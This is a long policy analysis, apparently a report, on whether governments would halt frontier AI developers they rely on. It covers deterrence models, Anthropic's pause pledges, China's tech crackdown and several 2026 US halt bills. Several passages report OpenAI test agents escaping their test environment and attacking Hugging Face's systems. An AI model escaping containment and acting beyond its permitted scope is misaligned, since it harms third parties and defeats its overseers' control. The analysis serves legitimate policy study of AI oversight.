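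ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the Italian armed forces did not depend on it. The case fits the claim that officials act more readily where reliance is low. The authority was also independent of the government, whose deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. The order did not affect OpenAI's training in the United States.

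A halt has few drawbacks for such a country but also prevents little harm. In an invented example, a model could do 1,000 units of harm worldwide, and one country could prevent 50 of them by banning the model at home. Even if the ban did only 5 units of harm to that country, officials would need to put the chance of the model doing harm above 10% before the ban was worthwhile. A European ban on ChatGPT would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in OpenAI's own test. The Commission has more influence than Italy because a developer might change how it tests its models to keep a market of 450 million people.

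Diplomacy is the other option. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress would take time.

### How the June order reached other countries

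The US government can stop a model in other countries without asking their governments. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses and government users in allied countries immediately lost access to both, without warning or contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some companies' automated work stopped mid-task. Customers who used the models through a large cloud platform also lost access, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

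Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Washington is legally able, and politically willing, to cut other countries off from frontier models. But this does not show that Washington would be willing to do without a model itself. An export restriction mostly harms foreign users, who cannot vote in American elections, so E is small. When Washington eased the order, it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

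Few countries can escape this dependence by training their own models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and to store the weights of an open model they can run themselves.

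Kimi K3 is a limited fallback because it is weaker than the best closed models and needs substantial hardware. In the July tests, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software weaknesses, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Even so, a defence ministry that held a copy would lose less in the next American halt, whoever ordered it.

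*Sovereign by necessity?* is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and it generalises from one episode. The order may have been an aberration, since access returned within weeks and no second order had become public by December. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. Allies may not wait to see whether it happens again. The United States kept the ability to deny its allies satellite navigation in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

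### China's campaign against its own companies

On November 3, 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share offering of Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba. The offering would have been the largest in history, raising more than $34 billion. Ten days before the suspension, Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, had publicly criticised China's financial regulators.

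Over the next two years, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. They ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it listed its shares in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

The campaign is strong evidence that a company's economic importance does not protect it from the government, at least in a one-party state. It is much weaker evidence about companies that the military relies on, because the Chinese armed forces did not depend on Ant's lending or Didi's ride-hailing. The regulators also kept the immediate disruption small. People could still pay with Ant's Alipay, and existing users could still order a car from Didi. The measures mostly stopped expansion, so they resembled a training halt more than a deployment halt.

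The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, argues that officials used the campaign to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. On her reading, Beijing already favoured AI while it was punishing the companies that would later build it.

### The turn once AI became a priority

Growth slowed in 2022, and that December China's leaders promised to support the platform companies. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, which investors took as the end of the campaign. In February 2025 Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, were in the audience when President Xi Jinping met with business leaders.

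China's AI regulation softened over the same period. A draft from April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that training data was accurate and to obtain a licence before offering any generative AI service. The final rules, published that July, dropped both requirements, and Reuters judged them "far less onerous". They still require companies to complete security assessments, file their algorithms with the government and uphold "core socialist values". They apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Zhang describes this as strategic leniency that may give Chinese developers a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

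The turn is consistent with the claim that strategic importance makes a state less willing to act against its companies. But officials may have relented because the campaign had frightened investors and growth had weakened, which is roughly what Lindblom's theory predicts. The strategic and economic changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

China checks public AI services before release more systematically than the United States does. Baidu, then one of the country's leading developers, showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until regulators cleared it at the end of August. This delay is the closest known case to the government halting deployment of a leading Chinese model, and officials were mainly concerned about the political content such chatbots might produce.

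No Chinese frontier developer is publicly known to have been ordered to stop training, or to withdraw a leading model because it was dangerous. The lack of reported orders is weaker evidence that none were given than it would be in the United States, because Chinese officials can give instructions privately and scholars have to infer much of Beijing's policy from speeches and successive drafts of its rules. The state punished Alibaba in 2021 but is not known to have halted work on the company's widely used Qwen models. However, no publicly reported incident at Alibaba compares with the attack on Hugging Face, so officials may have had no reason to act.

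China's armed forces would probably lose little at first if Beijing halted a developer. Journalists have found procurement notices in which military units ask for systems that use DeepSeek's models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, those units can keep running their copies whatever happens to the company. The greater loss would come later, when they needed a better model to keep up with the United States.

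Beijing has been willing to slow its AI companies for other reasons. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The ban was likely to bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but it risked leaving AI developers with less computing power. Beijing apparently accepted that risk to make the country less dependent on American suppliers.

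## Whether a power that officials are unwilling to use can secure a pause

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a frontier model off the EU market, but by early December it had only asked questions. A developer deciding whether to slow down might conclude that the Commission will never use this power, or might slow down in case it does. The effect of an unused power depends on four things that people often treat as one.

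Legal authority is permission to order a halt. The ability to enforce a halt means having the practical resources to do so, such as staff who can tell whether a developer has complied. Political will is officials' readiness to use a power they hold and accept the consequences. The fourth factor is what developers believe about that political will.

A government can have the legal authority, the practical ability or the will to halt an AI company without having all three. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, its authority was doubtful, but it had the will, and Anthropic complied within hours. The European Commission has clearer authority over models on the market, but few people to evaluate them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already make American AI companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation".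 A reader replied that no law lets anyone do this. The two may be discussing different things, because a government that can find every large data centre can slow the companies down but may still lack the authority to do so.

A company's expectation of an order matters most before officials issue one. The company will carry on if it expects no order, even if officials have privately decided to act, and it may stop if it wrongly expects one.

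### Why a threat can fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) explains why people ignore some threats that their opponents could easily carry out. Punishment usually harms the punisher too, and by the time it is due, the threat has already failed. The threatener would often rather let the matter drop, and an opponent who foresees this has no reason to give way. A threat is credible when its target expects that the threatener will prefer to carry it out when the time comes.

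The standard way to test a threat is backward induction, which Slantchev (2014) teaches in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. This means working out what the player with the last move would do, and then what the first player will do knowing this. A halt can be treated as a two-move game. The developer continues or stops, and if it continues, the government halts it or does nothing.

| Outcome | Developer | Government with other suppliers | Government with no other supplier |
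|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Developer continues, government does nothing | +2 | −30 | −30 |
| Developer continues, government halts it | −18 | −10 | −50 |

These figures are invented. The developer's are in billions of dollars, and the government's are in the units used earlier for the harm a halt does to it. A voluntary stop by the developer harms the government less than a halt the government orders, because the company can choose when to stop and nobody goes to court.

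With other suppliers, the government would lose 10 by halting the developer and 30 by doing nothing, so it would halt it. The developer foresees a loss of $18 billion and stops, and the government never has to use its power. With no other supplier, the government would lose 50 by halting the developer, so it would do nothing. The developer foresees this too and continues. The government then loses 30, but it would have lost only 20 if the developer had stopped voluntarily, so it would have been better off committing in advance to a halt.

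But if a voluntary stop would leave the government 40 worse off, the government doesn't want the developer to stop and has no reason to threaten it. Officials who wish they could enforce a pause need a way to commit themselves to doing so. Such a commitment would not help with a president who calls the danger a hoax, because he doesn't want to enforce a pause.

Slantchev shows that a threat's credibility depends only on whether the threatener would do better by carrying it out than by doing nothing. The threat does not have to hurt the target more than the threatener, although people sometimes say it does. A government could therefore credibly threaten a halt that would hurt the country more than the developer, as long as it thought the danger of not halting was even greater.

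Slantchev gives three ways to make a threat more credible. A government can reduce its own freedom of action, for instance by passing a law that takes the choice away from officials. It can change its future payoffs. For example, a regulator who will deal with the same four developers for years has a reason to carry out a threat against one of them even at a loss, because the others will see whether it follows through. It can also create a risk that neither side fully controls. American halt powers already work somewhat like this, because a developer cannot be sure which official will decide or what will prompt the decision.

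### How small a chance can deter

A developer that doesn't know what officials will do has to put a probability on it. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the government will halt it if it continues, L its loss from a halt, and G its gain from continuing. It should stop if

q × L > G

If a halt would cost the company $20 billion (L) and continuing would gain it $2 billion (G), the company does better to stop once it puts the chance of a halt (q) above 10%, or above about 9% if a halt would also wipe out the gain. A power that officials will probably never use can therefore still deter. With these figures, a company that puts the chance of a halt at 15% should stop, even though it expects not to be halted.

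Reliance lowers q, the chance of a halt, because officials who rely on a developer must think harm more likely before they will halt it. Suppose the developer thinks officials' estimate of the probability of harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Then q is the share of that range above the threshold at which officials would act.

| Developer's position | Lowest probability of harm for a halt | q | q × L |
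|---|---|---|---|
| One of four interchangeable suppliers | 1% | 90% | $18 billion |
| Sole supplier | 5% | 50% | $10 billion |
| Sole supplier on which the military relies far more | 9.5% | 5% | $1 billion |
| One of four that officials can only halt together | 12% | 0 | 0 |

Reliance can grow a lot without changing the developer's decision. An ordinary sole supplier still stops, since $10 billion is more than the $2 billion it would gain by continuing. The developer continues once the military has built so much on the model that officials would need to see a 9.5% chance of harm before halting it. Officials might therefore see no change in a company's behaviour as its importance grows, then lose their influence over it quite suddenly.

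Reliance can also lower L by making halts shorter, because officials who need a model will want it back soon. The June order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days. If a halt of that length cost a developer $1 billion, even a developer certain of being halted would not be deterred from seeking a gain of $2 billion. Competition raises G. If being first with a new model were worth $10 billion, q would have to exceed 50% to deter the developer at the original L.

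The threat of a halt also has to depend on what the developer does. Suppose a company that continues faces a 15% chance of a halt, but a company that slows down still faces 8%. Slowing down then removes only 7 percentage points of risk, worth $1.4 billion, and the company should continue. Developers may have learned from the June order that officials will use force, but also that a model with strong safeguards can still become a target.

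### Three jobs for a halt power

Deterring one reckless company takes the least political will. Officials only have to seem somewhat likely to act, and if competitors can replace the company, officials would lose little by carrying out the threat.

In an emergency, officials must be willing to order a halt, because the threat of one has already failed or was never relevant. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to attack Hugging Face. Fear of a halt might have led the company to isolate its tests better, but it could not have stopped the agents once the attack began. Officials would have to act within hours, though the halt might last only a few days. A visible attack would make them somewhat more willing by removing doubt about the danger. They are more likely to lack the ability than the will, because someone has to know which machines to switch off.

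The most demanding job is assurance, which means convincing each developer that its rivals will pause as well. Suppose a developer gains $4 billion if everyone pauses, because the whole industry becomes safer, but loses $16 billion if it pauses and any rival carries on. If r is the chance that all its rivals pause, it should pause only if

r × 4 > (1 − r) × 16

so r has to exceed 80%. With three rivals who decide independently, the developer must be about 93% sure of each one, since 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is roughly 0.8. A 10% chance of a halt was enough to deter a single company.

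The threat of a government halt can deter every developer without assuring any of them that its rivals will stop. Suppose four developers each privately put the chance of being halted at 15% and would stop because of it. None can see the others' estimates, so each may suspect that a rival with close ties to the Pentagon puts the chance at 5%. Officials can remove that doubt only if, for as long as the pause lasts, they are visibly ready to halt any leading developer, including the military's main supplier, even without a disaster to justify it.

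Companies also have trouble assuring each other that they will all pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a binding pact might also break American antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop releasing products are restricting output. A court could condemn the agreement without hearing the safety case for it. A purely voluntary pause carries little legal risk, but the features that would make it reliable, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an agreement. A law requiring developers to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Government can therefore help developers assure each other by making coordination lawful, as well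 as by threatening them.

No American order can bind a developer in China. A pause that included Chinese companies would need a credible threat between governments, most obviously that the leading country will restart development if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such an agreement over a 36-month pause. In its main scenario, cooperating throughout carries a 2.3% risk of disaster, while a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At that point the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even if its rival broke the agreement, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the model's baseline monitoring cost, the two sides can sustain the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the race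 risk is 28% instead of 80%, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

The dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But the model suggests that alarm about AI can weaken enforcement as well as strengthen it, because a leader terrified of a race will hesitate to start one as punishment.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

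Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models that crossed certain risk thresholds until it had adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an advocate of changing the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that the commitment was binding.

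Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the unconditional pledge. The policy gives a "collective action problem" as the reason, saying that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also blamed the political climate, writing that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's view of political will affected what it would promise, although a company giving up an expensive promise has an obvious reason to blame somebody else.

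The new promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
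| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be when a pause is most needed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not commit the company to doing so. A credible halt power could move a close race into the second situation by forcing the careless competitor to improve. However, Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every competitor, and a regulator that might not act would not provide it.

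In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. It acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", according to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never agree.

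On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No government had ordered the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

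The delay shows that a developer can pause briefly without assurance, but it is weaker evidence about long pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original start date or can check the new one. It concedes that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

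Another part of the November announcement better indicates how much Anthropic values assurance. The company said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable. It asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic therefore appears willing to wait about four to six times as long if the law also binds its rivals. This is a rough measure because a proposal to Congress is easier to make than a commitment, and Amodei may have asked for more than he expects to get.

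*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, suggests making commitments believable through "costly signals", actions that reveal a party's intentions because they require a sacrifice. The six-week delay could be such a signal to other developers. Amodei called it substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay would cost the company much. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the newly listed shares that day.

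Rivals also have to believe that Anthropic will keep its word. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments in February, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. As with a government's threat, whoever made the company's promise can later decide that the drawbacks of following through are too great.

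### The argument that there can be no pause without political will

The claim that a halt power is worthless without political will depends on five premises:

1. A frontier developer will pause for long only if it expects its rivals to pause too, or expects the government to halt it otherwise.
2. Developers cannot assure each other without the government.
3. A halt power changes developers' behaviour only if they believe that officials would use it.
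4. Developers' beliefs follow officials' real willingness.
5. Governments that rely on frontier developers are unwilling to halt them.

Nothing in 2026 clearly contradicts the first premise, since the voluntary pauses of known length lasted only weeks. The second is largely right in the United States, where antitrust law adds to the ordinary difficulty of trusting a competitor. The third is true, but it covers degrees of belief ranging from about 10% for deterrence to near certainty for assurance.

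The fourth premise is weaker. Officials have reasons to sound tougher than they are, and developers may believe them for a while, or fail to notice when officials really do change their minds. The fifth is too sweeping, as the June order showed. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI development would probably also enforce restraint on others. That may be true once a pause has begun, but the officials in this argument have not begun one.

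The argument is therefore strongest for a long, industry-wide training halt in a country whose officials do not want one. It does not show that an unwilling government's power is useless against a single company.

Political will can change, because a disaster could persuade officials within days and an election could replace them. A developer planning years ahead also has to consider the next government, so an unused power can already affect its investments. But the change may come too late. The attack on Hugging Face led to no known order, and a disaster bad enough to change officials' minds may already have done the damage that a pause would have prevented. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 changed who can pass a law in Congress, but the same administration still decides whether to restrict a model. A developer that expects a stricter government might even hurry to finish a training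 run first. A crisis can also make officials less willing to order a pause. *The Closing Window* warns that active conflict between the United States and China could increase pressure to build more advanced AI, because either side might think that such AI would win the war.

Unused powers also shape negotiations. OpenAI probably had export controls in mind when it agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, because the Commerce Department had just used them on Anthropic. A developer might likewise accept safety conditions to avoid an order that officials would rather not issue. However, a government that wants faster development will not use its leverage to get a training pause. Companies will also eventually test an empty threat, and if the government does not act, q falls for all of them.

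The objection about time is harder to answer. If Congress first had to create a halt power during an emergency, it could spend months on a bill while the danger grew. Commerce's June letter took effect the moment it arrived because officials already had a power they thought they could use. The AI Futures Project similarly says that preparation would make slowing the companies down more effective and less costly. If a halt power already exists, officials who change their minds about using it can act without waiting for new legislation.

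Having the power on paper helps most in an emergency. It gives developers much less assurance, because they have to decide whether to pause before they know if officials will ever be willing to use it. It also saves little time if nobody has trained the staff, arranged access to the data centres or decided who signs the order.

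## Legal designs that rely less on political will

Congress can change what happens when officials do nothing, and reduce the downsides they face if they halt a developer, though it can't make them want to halt one. Several 2026 bills try one of these approaches, but under each, the military's reliance on AI could still influence the outcome.

### Orders at an official's discretion

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with unclear authority and lack of preparation. The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. Once the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to take any of these steps, which do not include stopping a training run.

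The bill applies to a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Before giving an order, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The director could not veto the order. But the intelligence agencies use these models, and the National Security Agency has already resisted losing Mythos, so the agencies would probably advise against a shutdown unless the model threatened their own systems.

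As introduced, the bill probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they were inside another company's computers. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

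Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the model either. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, even a released model would not be covered in its first year, because it earned nothing the year before. Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires it to update every year which companies and technologies are covered. It could not remove the testing exclusion, which is part of the bill's definition of an incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the draft containing the exclusion is dated July 13, before the disclosure.

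Timing is another weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in three.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In the earlier example, continuing was worth $2 billion to the developer, so it could defy an order for 100 days before the fines equaled its gain. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a company more than the fines.

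Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give an American official express power to stop a domestic training run. The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary view, without warning the company if there was no time, but that order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

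After the attack on Hugging Face, the bill would have required OpenAI to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. The bill makes no exception for loss of control during testing. Commerce would have found it harder to justify an order to stop, because it would have needed to find that the agents might soon do harm on the scale the bill requires.

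Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer stretch export law for that purpose, as they arguably did in June. They could still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners.

Under both bills, the secretary "may" issue an order. The bills would help willing officials act quickly in an emergency, but an official who did not want to lose a supplier could decline to issue one.

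### Halts that last until someone lifts them

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) would make a halt the default. It would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would stop until a new cabinet department was running and had set rules and review processes. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

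Licensing applies the same default to one model at a time. It matters most when officials are divided or badly informed. In an earlier example, officials wrongly left a sole supplier alone because they trusted its own tests. Under a licensing rule, nobody would have to take responsibility for ordering a halt, because the developer would have to prove that the risk was low enough. A regulator could refuse to accept the company's own tests as proof.

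A default halt also gives officials who want faster AI development a reason to build a competent regulator, because nothing can be approved until one exists. But they have an equally strong reason to build a lenient one. A president could appoint a secretary who writes minimal rules and approves everything, and the Pentagon could press for quick clearance of a model it wants. The government's reliance on AI firms would then weaken the review rather than prevent the halt.

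Weaker versions of licensing impose requirements short of approval. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to give the department information about the model's training and architecture. The department is outside the Pentagon, but it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is familiar with defence needs.

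The race with China is the most serious objection to a default halt. If a new AI department took a year to hire staff and write rules, China could take the lead before American developers could resume. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies, so an AI department might take longer. Congress could set a deadline for the pause to end automatically, but opponents could then delay the department until the deadline passed.

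### Automatic triggers with a security waiver

American weapons buyers have worked under an automatic rule since the 1980s. The Nunn–McCurdy law, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy, applies when a programme's cost per unit rises too far. If it passes the current estimate by 25% or the original one by 50%, the law presumes that the programme will end. The defence secretary can save it by certifying to Congress that:

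- it is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably
- the new cost estimate is reasonable
- it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it
- its management can control further costs

Defence secretaries have certified most of the programmes that crossed this line, including the F-35 fighter in 2010. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, after its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion. The Pentagon instead cancelled a naval missile-defence programme in 2001 and an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008. After the second cancellation the Army still had its older Kiowa helicopters to fly, which fits the earlier finding that officials enforce rules more readily when they have a substitute.

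The record suggests that an AI trigger with the same waiver would rarely stop a model the military needed. The customer decides whether to use the waiver, just as the secretaries of war and the navy could defer antitrust suits in 1942. But certification still has some effect. Someone has to sign a statement that no alternative exists, and the Pentagon had to restructure the Sentinel program to continue it.

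A law for AI could make the waiver harder to abuse. For example, work on a model could stop automatically when an agent escaped from a test, and resume only if an official outside the Pentagon certified that it was safe. A separate waiver could keep the armed forces' existing copies running for 30 days at a time. Congress would have to choose a measurable trigger. An escape is harder to establish than a cost overrun, which shows up in the accounts, because the developer might dispute it and would usually have the best evidence. The developer might also look less hard for incidents if finding one stopped its work.

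### Exempting models already in military use

Exempting the military's own copies of an AI model may make a deployment halt easier to justify, depending on how much of the danger comes from those copies.

In the earlier invented figures for the sole supplier, a halt cost 50, the harm at stake was 1,000 and the threshold was 5%. Suppose an exemption reduces the cost to 25.

| Share of the danger from military copies | Harm a halt could still avert | Lowest probability for a halt |
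|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 800 | 3.1% |
| Half | 500 | 5% |
| Three fifths | 400 | 6.3% |

The exemption helps only if the military's share of the danger is smaller than the share of the cost that the exemption removes. In this example, that means less than half. Military copies may well be more dangerous than the others, because the Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse and the intelligence agencies use models for offensive cyber operations. But some military copies run on closed networks, where an accident may spread less easily.

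None of the three bills plainly exempts the armed forces, but their wording has different effects:

| Bill | What it provides on national security |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No exemption; tells Homeland Security to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security |
| FRONTIER Act | Excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk |
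| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sponsors' summary mentions no exemption |

Read literally, the Kill Switch Act would require Anthropic to be able to shut down Claude Gov, but Anthropic cannot shut down copies that the government holds. The Pentagon's Emil Michael feared a similar power when he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. If the bill passed, the Pentagon would surely ask the Department of Homeland Security to exempt government-held copies from the rules.

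Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against a model would also cover modified versions of it unless the order provided otherwise, so suspending Claude would by default stop Anthropic from supplying Claude Gov. But because the order would restrict the developer's actions, a copy the Pentagon already held would probably keep running. The commerce secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, creating an exemption that the law doesn't explicitly provide. Developers could delay publishing their safety report on a confidential national-security deployment if they sent it to the Commerce Department.

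The ban says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, which leaves it unclear whether the federal government could run its own project. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the answer would depend largely on whether "entity" does.

A defence exemption is harder to write into a halt on training, because public and military models would probably come out of the same production process, unlike Boeing's airliners and fighters. If the law exempted training for defence, every developer with a Pentagon contract could describe its next training run as defence work.

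### Keeping a substitute ready

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude because it had relied on one model. A law could require the Pentagon to keep a second supplier's model tested, cleared for classified networks and connected to the same tools, and to practise switching between them. Officials could then halt one company with much less disruption to the military. The government would have to pay for models it hardly used, much as it does for other kinds of spare capacity.

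Second suppliers don't help if officials halt every leading developer at once. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security is to consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would partly avoid the problem because it would still be available if officials halted everyone's newest models, but it would perform worse and wouldn't help if it had the same dangerous flaw.

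The same part of the bill also directs the department to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is a sensible precaution, but it becomes a stronger reason to leave a model running as more operations depend on that model.

### Evaluators and decision-makers outside the defence chain

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, so that officials have a source of information other than the developers. The requirement would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The verifiers would see unredacted records, cover models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months. If a verifier found that a model's safeguards fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic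 risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

These verifiers would pass a model if its "anticipated benefits" outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the bill does not exclude military benefits from that comparison. A verifier might therefore accept a greater danger from a model that the armed forces badly needed. The bill also lets each developer choose its verifier, as companies choose their auditors. However, the verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry, and it could lose its licence for poor work.

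The bill would not require the secretary to act even after a clear warning. Courts could not easily force a halt, because the bill lets a developer challenge an order but gives nobody a matching right to demand one. Congress could change this by making an order mandatory after a verifier's warning, or by letting state attorneys general sue when the secretary failed to act. Judges might still defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it declined to make the military keep an unwanted supplier.

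States have no armed forces that depend on frontier models for combat or intelligence, so a state regulator would have less reason to protect a supplier. But section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws among the section's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce parts of the federal law, but could not issue emergency orders. A state halt would also affect users and developers nationwide, and a state that acted alone might only cause a developer to move its offices elsewhere.

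A separate federal agency would also be outside the defence chain, but the president might still control it. Sanders and Casar want a cabinet department, and the president could fire its head at will. Members of independent commissions have traditionally had more protection from removal, yet Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025.

### A halt that China matches

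An agreement with China would reduce how much of its AI lead the United States would lose by halting training, and so weaken the argument that defence officials are most likely to use against a halt.

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to use tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from developing it. The bill would take effect whether or not China had agreed to a halt. Congress could instead pass a law that takes effect once the president certifies that China has begun an equivalent halt. Defence and intelligence officials would supply most of the evidence for that certification, so the American halt might never begin if they doubted China's compliance or opposed halting.

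A reciprocal halt would also be difficult to combine with a broad military exemption. If both countries exempted their armed forces, each would suspect the other of moving its best researchers into exempt projects, which would be the hardest for inspectors to see. To make a halt both acceptable to the Pentagon and believable to Beijing, lawmakers would probably have to limit the exemption to copies of existing models.

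### The bills after the November elections

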